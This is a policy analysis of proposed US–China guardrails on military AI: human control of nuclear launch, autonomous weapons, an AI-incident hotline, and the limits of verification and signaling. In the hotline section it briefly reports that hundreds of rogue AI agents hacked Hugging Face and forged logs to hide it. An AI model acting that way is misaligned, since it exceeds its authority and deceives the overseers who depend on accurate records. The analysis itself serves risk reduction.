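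According to CNAS (2026), the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable AI, without a supplier's guardrails, to stay ahead of its competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. Getto accepts part of this argument but says the limits should come from law, so that neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley sets them alone. Jiang agreed with Anthropic about the technology, saying that current language models lack the predictability, robustness and safety that lethal autonomous weapons would need.

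The dispute shows that the administration objected strongly to a limit that someone else could enforce, but it does not prove that the Pentagon planned to build weapons the Shenzhen rule would forbid. Anthropic could refuse to supply its model for a forbidden use, while nobody can enforce the rule that Bessent described. His rule is also looser, because it applies only to major actions, whereas Anthropic's restriction applied to fully autonomous weapons of any size. The dispute also involved the definitions in Directive 3000.09, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends updating.

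### Would either military have to change a program?

Washington is expanding its autonomous forces quickly, and the rule has not visibly slowed this work. In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems; *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes the new office. On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, shortly after the Shenzhen meeting, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

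China is building similar systems. Those it has demonstrated include the Jetank, an aircraft that carries a swarm of drones, and the JARI-USV-A, an unmanned patrol ship, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. In September Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle", according to AsiaOne.

Both countries could keep all these programs under the starting rule, since a person would still order each operation. The autonomy rule could affect swarms and unmanned ships if they adopted the American definition of autonomy and counted large attacks as major. It might affect cyber tools most, but the public knows less about those than about the other programs.

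Two narrower requirements would be harder for engineers and commanders to meet than anything Bessent described. An unmanned ship that lost contact would have to hold its fire, which would make a navy less able to fight when its communications are jammed. A cyber tool would have to stop before entering a nuclear command system unless a person had specifically approved it, which would slow cyber operations and sometimes make them fail. The Sisson and Jiang proposals come closest to the cyber requirement, but neither government has publicly endorsed them.

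## Hotlines for AI incidents

Even a cyber tool with strict limits will sometimes get into the wrong network. Its owner must then decide whether to admit this to a rival, and how soon. A hotline might keep the victim from treating the accident as the start of a war, though it can't repair the damage.

### One call, minute by minute

This hypothetical case builds on Jiang's scenario, in which a defensive AI is mistaken for an attacker. Tension is high in the South China Sea. Criminals have taken over servers at a Chinese telephone company and are using them to probe an American military network in Hawaii. The AI system that defends the network traces the probes and disables the equipment they came through. The same equipment happens to carry data from a Chinese early-warning radar.

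| Minute | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI system disables the phone company's equipment | A command post loses the data from one radar |
| 4 | An operator notices that the system is acting outside its own network | Officers telephone the radar station and check satellite data |
| 7 | The operator stops the system | Engineers find hostile commands from an American address |
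| 15 | A duty officer learns that the equipment is Chinese and decides to report | Commanders discuss moving missiles out of their bases |
| 18 | First message: the action was unintended, has stopped and is under investigation | The duty desk authenticates the message and acknowledges it |
| 25 | Engineers collect the commands that the system sent | The desk informs the command post |
| 40 | Second message: which equipment was hit and how to restore it | Engineers test the instructions |
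| 75 | Officials prepare a fuller account | The radar data return |

The trigger for a hotline message has to be simple enough for a duty officer to apply. It could be any AI action that affected a network in the other country and that no person specifically approved. If the officer had to wait until investigators understood the cause, the first message might take days.

Sometimes the owner will not know about an incident. Nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and tried to hide it by forging logs, as Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*. The victim should therefore be able to start the exchange too. In the example, the Chinese desk could have asked at minute 7 whether American software was responsible, and might have got an answer sooner.

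If a call required the president's authorization, the message would have to wait until someone had reached him and explained the problem. A duty officer could immediately send a message approved in advance. But a fairly junior official would then be admitting fault on behalf of the government, so the first message should contain very little.

The desk that answers the hotline needs staff at all hours, translators, and engineers it can reach quickly. The existing lines do not meet these needs well. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Elmgren and Koh write that the US–China defense line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. They add that the people on the existing lines lack the expertise to explain an AI failure or judge how serious it is.

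Hotline messages need authentication because someone who took over an AI system might also fake the call explaining the incident, and software can now imitate an official's voice. Text encrypted with keys the two governments have exchanged by hand is safer than a voice call. The receiving desk could also confirm the message through an embassy. These checks verify who sent the message but not whether it is true.

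Elmgren and Koh propose that callers share only technical facts and leave out intelligence and questions of blame. In the example, the Americans would give the time, the equipment affected and the commands sent, but not explain how they had traced the probes. Chinese engineers could still use the commands to find and close the weakness that let the system in. The United States would then lose a way into the phone company's network, so reporting honestly could mean giving up useful access, which the launch promise does not require.

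The Chinese desk would then pass the message to the people who were about to react. They could check that the hostile commands had stopped, and delay moving missiles until the engineers had tested the repair. Eighteen minutes would be too long if missiles were already in the air. The call is more useful for decisions that take an hour or more, such as whether to raise the alert level or retaliate.

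A hotline message would also come too late if the Chinese network had its own defensive AI that struck back at minute 1. Jiang wants a hotline because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. But people also have to write, send and read the messages, so a hotline can help only after someone has stopped the software.

### What the governments have settled

Very little is public about the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. Neither government has named the office that will run it, and the negotiators are too senior to staff it overnight themselves. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of Bessent's talks with He Lifeng. Chen reported before the talks that Beijing might choose Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates Chinese technology policy,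 to lead its side instead of He.

There is still no public definition of an incident. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Washington had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would clearly include the radar case. By mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported, the plan was for alerts about serious incidents involving each country's "superintelligence models", which might exclude ordinary defensive software.

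It is also unclear whether the channel covers military systems, because a separate agreement covers military crisis communications. Before the talks, Washington was mostly interested in AI-directed cyberattacks, and it had raised the idea of American and Chinese laboratories policing themselves and sharing information. This suggests that the channel was designed mainly for commercial models.

There is also no sign that the channel is working. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By early December neither government had announced that it was open.

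A duty to report incidents seems unlikely. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Experts' proposals are also voluntary. Xiao would start with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and formalize them later. Her broad list of subjects includes unexpected behavior by advanced models, major AI-enabled cyber events and failures of critical infrastructure.

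Elmgren and Koh define an incident more narrowly, as the malfunction, compromise or misuse of an AI system in a way that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The risks they list include unintended effects across borders, but a radar link that fails for 75 minutes may not endanger anyone directly. They would also send clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels, and at minute 18 the Chinese side can't know whether the failure is such an act. A definition for military use should cover any interference with warning or nuclear command, however little physical damage it does.

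### Who would run the desk

Both governments may struggle to staff the channel properly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September agreement, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the officials who know how to test advanced models have little power and the powerful ones can't evaluate them. It argues that when leaders endorse talks without fixing this gap, they get "a channel, not a process".

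In Washington, most of the testing expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office with no regulatory authority. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and the Treasury has traditionally done little work on AI. In Beijing, the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the military all have a stake in AI, but none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of advanced models.

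In the radar case, the people who understood the failure would be the operators of a military network, who might have no connection to CAISI or the Treasury. The most important arrangement may therefore be an internal procedure for getting their report to the hotline desk within minutes, which each government can set up without the other's permission.

Experts disagree about which agencies should run a hotline for AI incidents. Jiang wants a dedicated military line. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies, because military contacts are especially likely to be disrupted when relations worsen. In one option they describe, the State Department would lead on the American side with support from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry would be paired with its internet regulator. The State Department already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices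 with Moscow.

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* suggests a standing forum with military and nonmilitary groups, modeled on existing talks about safety at sea. Officials would use the forum to agree on definitions and notification procedures, and to review incidents after they happen. The existing defense hotlines would handle incidents involving military AI "in the physical world", such as a stray drone.

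A military line would be faster for the radar case, since both the operators and the alarmed commanders are military personnel, but a civilian line is more likely to be open. The two governments could have both and require each desk to accept any message and pass it on, so callers would not lose time deciding whether a phone company's equipment was a civilian or military matter.

### The line to Moscow

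Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when ordinary diplomatic communication had proved alarmingly slow. The Soviet embassy sent its telegrams by Western Union messenger, and its ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

The 1963 link carried text, which gave leaders time to read and think before they replied. Each country used its embassy in the other's capital to deliver the tapes needed to decode its messages. Operators tested the link every hour so that a fault would not go unnoticed until a crisis.

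One use of the hotline closely resembles the radar case. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft toward the ship, close to the fighting and to Soviet naval forces. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate. The message was short and explained a movement that the Soviets could observe.

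Under their 1971 accidents agreement, the two countries must notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 3 extends the duty to signs of interference with missile warning systems or their communications, if they could create the same risk. China is not a party, but this clause would fit the radar case almost exactly. The government that detects the interference must report it, even if it doesn't know who caused it.

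Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organization Founders Pledge, proposes a similar agreement for AI. For example, if an American drone malfunctioned or lost contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, Washington would call Beijing to explain that the drone's behavior was unintended. He also suggests giving notice of major AI training runs and new military AI systems, as the 1971 agreement required for some missile launches. Those notices would reveal much more than an accident report, and neither government seems close to accepting them.

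### The lines to Beijing

The United States and China agreed on a secure telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and on a defense line in 2008. They added video to the defense line in 2015 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016. Few other pairs of rivals have set up so many hotlines. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland 2026), a critical history of these lines, finds that Beijing has rarely used them in a crisis.

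| Year | Incident | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
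| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Milley reassures his counterpart over the defense line |
| 2022 | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | American defense chiefs can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defense minister refuses a call |

The 2001 collision killed the Chinese pilot and forced the American plane to make an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Elmgren and Koh add that calls on the presidential line went unanswered. The foreign ministry's 12-hour delay concerned a call to a different office, so both accounts may be right. A similar wait in the radar case would last nearly ten times as long as that case's whole timeline.

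The balloon incident was even more discouraging, because the Americans thought the defense line existed for this kind of event. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call after the shootdown, but the Chinese defense ministry declined, saying that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The 2020 call went much better. Unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon that Beijing feared a surprise attack. According to Ruhl, Milley reportedly promised his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." China evidently wants to hear from Washington when it thinks an attack may be close, which is encouraging for the radar case, though Milley had days to arrange his call.

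Crisis Group, an organization that works to prevent wars, gives the hotlines and regular defense talks some credit for the absence of a major incident after 2001, though it calls their use imperfect. It's hard to know how much they deserve, because most crisis calls are secret and other factors also kept the peace.

### Why the phone keeps ringing

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, a historian of these hotlines, doubts that a new one would change much. She argues that Chinese officials will not talk to Washington until the leadership has settled its position, which can take days. Officials below the top leadership have little authority to improvise, and contact with a foreign government can expose them to accusations of foreign influence.

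Freeman and McFarland also think the silence is partly deliberate. Chinese strategists often describe a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and a quick call to calm things down would give up that chance. They cite Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing prioritizes secrecy and its ability to retaliate over reassurance.

Better procedures could help if officials are silent because they lack authority, but no equipment will make leaders answer if silence serves them. The record partly supports both explanations. In 1999 the president himself refused the call, so the timidity of junior officials can't be the only cause.

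The best reply to Freeman is Ruhl's suggestion, which she and McFarland take up themselves, that a text line could let a lower-level official acknowledge a message without formally answering it. Unlike an unanswered phone call, a text also delivers its message even if nobody replies. In the radar case, the Chinese commanders could read the American explanation while their leaders were still deciding what to say.

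This works less well in the other direction. If Chinese software had disabled an American radar, someone in Beijing would have to approve the first message, and Washington might wait for hours. China's leaders could avoid this delay by approving a few standard messages in advance for the first hour, such as "we did not order this and are investigating". But they might not trust a duty officer to choose the right one.

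Practice might help with that. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies so that officials get used to the channel. Crisis Group suggests joint crisis simulations. Ruhl sees Beijing's habit of ignoring calls as a reason to work harder on a shared culture of using hotlines. That is a fair point, but nearly three decades of agreements have not yet created such a culture.

Beijing's own objection is that hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near China, because it expects to be able to talk its way out of trouble. Freeman and McFarland sum this up as "seatbelts for speeders". According to an article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong-based website, Washington uses its emphasis on managing crises after they begin as an excuse for military provocations, whereas China would rather prevent crises.

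The objection is reasonable for ships and aircraft. Most dangerous encounters happen near China's coast, so a rule that makes them safer also makes it easier for American forces to stay there. The objection is less convincing for AI accidents, because both countries run cyber operations against each other and either could make this mistake. A hotline that protected the United States after its own accident would also protect China after a Chinese one.

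But a commander who expects to be able to apologize within twenty minutes might still give defensive software more freedom. One answer would be to require a government that reports an accident to switch off the function that caused it until engineers have found the fault. That would discourage carelessness, but also reporting, since a military in a crisis might prefer to keep its defenses on and say nothing. A short shutdown, limited to actions outside the owner's network, seems a tolerable compromise.

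### Would anyone believe the caller?

A country preparing a strike could also use the channel to make its attack easier by falsely claiming a malfunction. It could blind a radar, call to apologize, and launch during the resulting delay.

Neither government has readily believed the other when it called an incident an accident. Washington blamed the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, on a targeting error. Clinton apologized and the United States paid compensation, but Beijing found the explanation unconvincing and rejected it. In 2023 Beijing said its balloon was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, and Washington called it a spy balloon. General Milley later said that high winds had probably carried it over the United States. Beijing's explanation may therefore have been partly true, but that would have been very hard to establish on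 the day.

A simple calculation helps to explain what would make a call believable. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that the Chinese commanders think an accident and an attack equally likely. An honest government would call 80% of the time, and an attacker would call with a false excuse just as often. After the call, the chance that it was an accident is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8) = 50%,

so the call has told them nothing. Now suppose that the caller also provides what the engineers need to restore the radar link. An honest government might do this 70% of the time and an attacker only 5%, because an attacker wants the radar to stay blind. If the link comes back, the chance of an accident rises to

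0.7 / (0.7 + 0.05) ≈ 93%.

In a severe crisis, the commanders might start out 90% sure that it was an attack. The same help would then leave the chance of an accident at

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 61%.

The second message in the timeline is therefore far more useful than the first and should arrive as early as possible. A caller could also take other steps that an attacker would want to avoid, such as keeping nearby bombers on the ground where satellites can see them. None of this is conclusive, since an attacker might restore one radar if it had a way to disable the others.

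An honest caller can also be wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face forged their logs, so an American officer could unknowingly pass on a false account written by an AI system. Militaries can reduce this risk by keeping records that the AI system cannot alter. The caller should also say which facts a person has checked.

Lying on a hotline makes the other side slower to believe the next message. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter used the Moscow link to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, which Carter publicly called false. The link survived, and in 1983 the US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still considered it "invaluable in major crises". But fear of losing credibility restrains a government only if it expects to need the line again, and a government about to launch a nuclear first strike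 may not care.

The Chinese commanders can use the message even if they do not believe it. Unless they fear losing most of their missiles in the next half hour, they can keep their forces ready, leave the missiles where they are and wait to see whether the radar data return.

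## What each side could check

When the radar link comes back, the Chinese commanders can see for themselves that the American instructions worked. Neither government has a similar way to check the other's promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch.

Arms inspectors usually check physical things. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), inspectors tracking civilian nuclear material start with each government's declaration of how much it has and where. They then measure the material on site, monitor the facilities and follow up tips from intelligence agencies about undeclared ones. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this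 test with research into the inner workings of neural networks, which has not yet produced evidence that AI experts in general would accept as conclusive.

Human control is even harder to inspect than software because it depends on what a person would do in a future crisis.

### Why a visit would prove little

To confirm that no machine can launch American nuclear weapons, an inspector would have to trace the path of a launch order from the president to the missiles. The inspector would learn which command posts, links and codes the order depends on, which are among the most useful secrets an enemy could have. The two countries would also have to agree on which systems to open to inspection. According to Su and colleagues, "nuclear command, control and communications" in China mainly means the software of technical control systems, while the American term includes the infrastructure for situational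 awareness, planning and decision-making.

Even a full inspection would soon be out of date. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a government could update its software after the inspectors left, which is much faster than building another missile. The 1998 promise by the United States and China not to aim nuclear missiles at each other had the same weakness, since crews can quickly restore the targets. Inspectors could leave a device that reports every change, or the government could build the permitted code into hardware, so that cheating would require new chips.

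With the monitoring device in place, an innocent software update on the eve of a conflict might look like a violation. This would be a serious drawback in a nuclear command system, because a military that expected a cyberattack would have good reason to patch its software just then.

Good AI inspectors would be hard to hire. AMC Insights (2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would also have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is a vaguer task than checking whether a sample contains sarin, as a chemical weapons inspector can.

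Suppose inspectors watch a drill in a command center, where an officer reads the computer's recommendation, pauses and approves it. The inspectors could not tell whether the officer weighed the recommendation carefully or approves everything. A year of records might not help, because an officer who accepted all 1,000 recommendations could have been right every time.

A military could test how well an officer catches bad AI recommendations by planting errors. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were deliberately wrong, catching 18 would show that the human check is useful, while catching only two would show that it is close to a formality. But a rival that saw these results would learn how often a false recommendation gets through, which would help it plan a deception.

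### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Lonergan reports that Bessent called "moving from opaque to more transparency" on AI very important. Transparency can also make a country easier to attack, and the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) work out when that risk is too high. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, they ask why countries seldom agree to limit weapons even when both would save money. Part of the reason, and the usual explanation, is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. A government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it refuses because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

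An agreement must therefore be transparent enough that cheating would probably be caught. It must also be secure enough that the inspecting country gains more by keeping the agreement than by exploiting what it has learned.

Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, a government will refrain from building a banned weapon if

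(λ + (1 − λ) × τ) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, after which everyone knows about it. If it does not succeed, monitoring detects it with probability τ. S is the most that keeping the agreement can be worth to the government, which it would lose if the attempt were discovered. G is how much better off the government would be with a working weapon than if it were caught, and k is the cost of the attempt.

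Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. The right side is then 5, and the left side reaches 5 only if monitoring catches at least 44% of attempts (τ ≥ 44%). The second requirement limits how high the detection rate can be. If inspectors could detect up to 60% of attempts without learning anything dangerous, any rate between 44% and 60% would support an agreement. If they would learn too much at 20%, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want one.

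Historical cases fit this fairly well. In the 1990s Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections even after suspending its weapons programs, because it feared the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor by its own means.

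Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when a capability is small, quick to change and similar to civilian technology, when the military runs the sites, and when other secrets are kept nearby. AI in a nuclear command system has all of these features. The system to be inspected is itself secret, because anyone who knows how a launch order travels also knows where to stop it. China would risk more than the United States. It has fewer missiles, and much less about its command system is public, so its rival would learn more from the same inspection.

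But the inequality also shows when a rule needs no inspectors. If AI Frontiers is right that leaders do not want a machine to make the launch decision, G is small. With G at 5 instead of 60, the right side falls below zero, and the government would keep the rule even if τ were zero. If its leaders later feared a strike that would kill them, G might rise to 60, and the agreement would then need monitoring that neither side would allow. Coe and Vaynman had weapons programs in mind, not rules about who makes a decision, so this is only an analogy. Still, it suggests that the launch rule can hold without verification as long as neither side is tempted to break it.

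### The four guardrails compared

For early warning, the table uses the rule of independent confirmation.

| Guardrail | What breaking it would gain | What the other side could observe | Partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over launch | Little in peacetime; certain retaliation if leaders expect to be killed | Almost nothing before a launch | American law and policy; China's no-first-use doctrine; procurement notices; exercises with launch crews |
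| Independent confirmation of warnings | A few minutes, and the savings from merged systems | Radars and satellites, but not the software behind them | Published American practice; purchases of new sensors; warning exercises |
| No major military action by AI alone | Speed, and forces that can fight when jammed | How ships and drones behave; traces of a cyber tool, but not who approved it | The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons; procurement; exercises |
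| Incident channel | A hidden mistake, and continued access to the rival's network | Whether the desk answers, and whether its information is correct | Test calls; response times in past crises |

The incident channel is the easiest to check because each government can test it by sending messages, as operators did on the Moscow line. Once the US–China channel opens, daily test messages at irregular times would show whether somebody is on duty and how long a reply takes. They would not show whether Beijing, which has often been silent in past crises, would answer in a new one, or whether either side was concealing an incident.

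Each country could partly check whether the other was following a rule on early warning. Large radars are impossible to hide, and each country can track the other's satellites. Washington could therefore tell whether China had both kinds of sensor, but not whether the data from both passed through the same program.

For autonomous weapons, Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules about behavior that others can see, such as how an unmanned ship acts near other vessels. A ship that kept its distance would comply, whatever its code. Governments could also regulate physical features. Some Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile, including conventional ones, because nobody could tell from the outside which carried nuclear warheads. Su and colleagues similarly think a ban on autonomous nuclear weapons might have to cover every platform that can carry nuclear as well as conventional warheads.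 Such a rule would also forbid weapons that nobody is worried about.

Neither approach would work for cyber tools. Colin Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, writes that offensive software can sit on civilian networks as well as military ones, and that even a drone or satellite that uses AI looks much like one that does not.

The launch rule is the hardest of the four to check. Lamberth and Scharre say an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command, and the history of the Soviet Perimeter system suggests they are right. Bruce Blair described the system publicly only in 1993, years after it entered service, though American intelligence may have known about it earlier.

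The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, quoted by Mittelsteadt (2021) in *AI Verification*, set a classic standard for verification, which is to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. This is feasible with missiles, because building enough of them to matter takes years. The standard is harder to meet with an automatic launch system, because the first clear sign of a violation might be the launch.

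Making the promise legally binding would not solve this. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has made little difference to whether past agreements succeeded. States usually comply because they fear that a rival will respond to a violation in kind, and the rival can do that only if it detects the violation.

The partial evidence varies in quality. A law is stronger evidence than a policy statement, because officials who built a banned system would have to break the law and hide the spending from Congress. Procurement notices can show what a military wants to buy, but they omit secret purchases. Exercises show that launch crews still train, though an automated system could be ready to replace them. All of this evidence is easier to find in the United States, so Beijing can check Washington's promise better than Washington can check Beijing's.

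### What partial measures would show

The two governments could exchange definitions at almost no risk. Brookings and Tsinghua have already tried this unofficially with their parallel glossaries. Kahl proposes that the governments agree on categories of AI failure and on what counts as an accidental or unauthorized disruption. These steps can clarify what each side has promised, though not whether it keeps the promise. If the Chinese definition of human control allowed a leader to approve automatic retaliation in advance, Washington would learn that Beijing thinks the Lima sentence permits this.

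Published doctrine offers a little more assurance, because a government's own officials can hold it to what it has said. The United States has published its rule on humans in the loop, and India has publicly described the political council that alone can authorize a nuclear strike. Su and colleagues propose that every nuclear-armed state publish a declaration on how it will use AI in its nuclear forces. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have gone further by barring the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Such a rule is easier to enforce at home because auditors can trace money more easily than they can judge who made a decision.

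Each country can review the safety of its own nuclear system without revealing secrets to the other. Investigators with full access look for ways an accident, a mistake or an intruder could lead to a launch. The United States conducted such a "fail-safe" review in 2022, according to Su and colleagues, who want future reviews to cover AI model failures and information security threats. They cite no Chinese equivalent.

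In a parallel version, each government would conduct its own review and tell the other when it had finished and which kinds of failure it had looked for, but would not share the findings. Kahl similarly suggests that the two sides exchange their testing principles and processes "(not code)". Perry World House notes that commercial standards for testing AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than a classified program. The two governments could therefore name a published standard and each promise to apply it.

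Parallel reviews look like the best of these partial measures, because only they let the people checking see everything. Those people could plant errors to find weak human checks, then correct the training or the software. That would make an accidental launch less likely even if the other side did not believe the announced results. The other side would still have to take those results on trust, and a government could always ignore its own investigators.

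Joint tabletop exercises would test people rather than machines. Officials from both countries would talk through how they would respond to an invented crisis, such as a lost radar link and a computer that recommends moving missiles. Sun Chenghao proposes joint crisis simulations in his reply to Sisson, and Kahl suggests that each military notify the other of exercises with AI-enabled forces and share safety lessons afterward. A tabletop exercise could reveal that nobody on one side knows who may overrule the computer. But it would be poor evidence of how a real command system works, because the players know the other side is watching and can act more cautious than they are.

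Technical research might one day allow a real inspection. Mittelsteadt proposes letting inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon that AI must not control, such as the software that fires it. They would trace where each part gets its commands. If a command could come from a part they weren't allowed to examine, they would assume that an AI might be sending it. Afterward they could check the software against its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.

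Mittelsteadt designed the method for machines such as drones and says it needs more research. It would suit nuclear command badly because inspectors would most need to see the part that accepts a launch order, which is also what a government would most want to keep secret. Tracing the order to a keyboard would also show only that someone had pressed the keys. Lamberth and Scharre hope for future methods that could confirm what a program does without revealing the program. These would ease the secrecy problem but would not show why the person pressed the keys. American and Chinese engineers could start by trying such methods on a commercial drone, which contains few secrets.

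## How a narrow agreement could build trust, and why it might not

A government that can't inspect its rival's command system can still ask what it learns from the rival's promises. Skeptics of narrow agreements answer that it learns next to nothing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments mostly promise what they would have done anyway.
2. Such a promise costs them nothing.
3. A government that means to break the promise will therefore make it as readily as one that means to keep it, so the promise reveals nothing about intentions.
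4. The other side therefore has no new reason for trust.

The first step comes from research on why governments keep treaties, and the rest from the theory of signaling.

### Why governments keep easy promises

By the early 1990s a group of scholars had found that governments keep most of their treaties, even though other governments rarely punish violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that governments may choose treaties that are easy to keep. They imagine a school board member who wants to show that orchestra rehearsals waste money. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and at fifteen in a district that has not, and finds about the same number. But the orchestras with less time to practice may have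 switched to easier music, so the equal counts don't show that rehearsals are a waste.

She failed to measure the difficulty of the music. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call the equivalent "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what governments would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest comparing the agreement with the situation when it was signed, or with the trend. By this measure even some famous arms agreements look shallow, such as SALT II, which left room for strategic arsenals to grow by 50–70%.

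The Lima sentence looks even shallower, since neither country is known to have planned to automate the launch decision. A rule against warning sensors sharing software would have some depth for a military that was merging its systems. A real duty to report incidents would have considerable depth, because a government would sometimes have to admit what it would rather hide.

Deeper agreements are harder to sustain. In a worked example, Downs and colleagues start with two countries that each charge a 100% tariff. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country punishes a violation for two periods. A cut of about 37% holds only if the punishment never ends, and no larger cut holds at all. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

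Downs and colleagues object to treating a good record of keeping easy promises as evidence that governments will keep hard ones, not to shallow agreements as such. So the first step of the skeptical argument applies well to the launch rule, but it does not by itself show that the rule is useless.

### What a signature reveals

A costly signal is an action that a trustworthy government is more willing to take than an untrustworthy one is. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other with such signals if they are willing to run bigger risks for cooperation than untrustworthy sides would be.

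An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a cheap promise and a costly step. Suppose that Washington is 90% sure that Beijing will keep human control over nuclear launch. A sincere government, meaning one that intends to keep control, always signs a promise to do so. An insincere one signs 95% of the time, because the signature costs it almost nothing. Once Beijing has signed, Washington's confidence should be

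(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 90.5%.

Now suppose that Beijing takes a costly step that 60% of sincere governments would take, but only 10% of insincere ones. Washington's confidence should then rise to

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 98%.

The table adds a more suspicious Washington, and the case in which Beijing declines to take the costly step.

| Starting confidence | After a signature | After a costly step | After Beijing declines the step |
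|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.5% | 98% | 80% |
| 50% | 51% | 86% | 31% |

Repeating the promise at every summit would help only a little. Even if an insincere government decided separately each time whether to sign, ten signatures would raise confidence in a government's sincerity from 90% to only 94%. In practice, an insincere government that had signed once would almost certainly sign again, so the gain would be even smaller.

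The last column shows a drawback of asking for a more demanding step. In this example, 40% of sincere governments decline it, perhaps because it would expose a military secret, and Washington would then trust them less than before. This is a reasonable argument for starting with an easier one.

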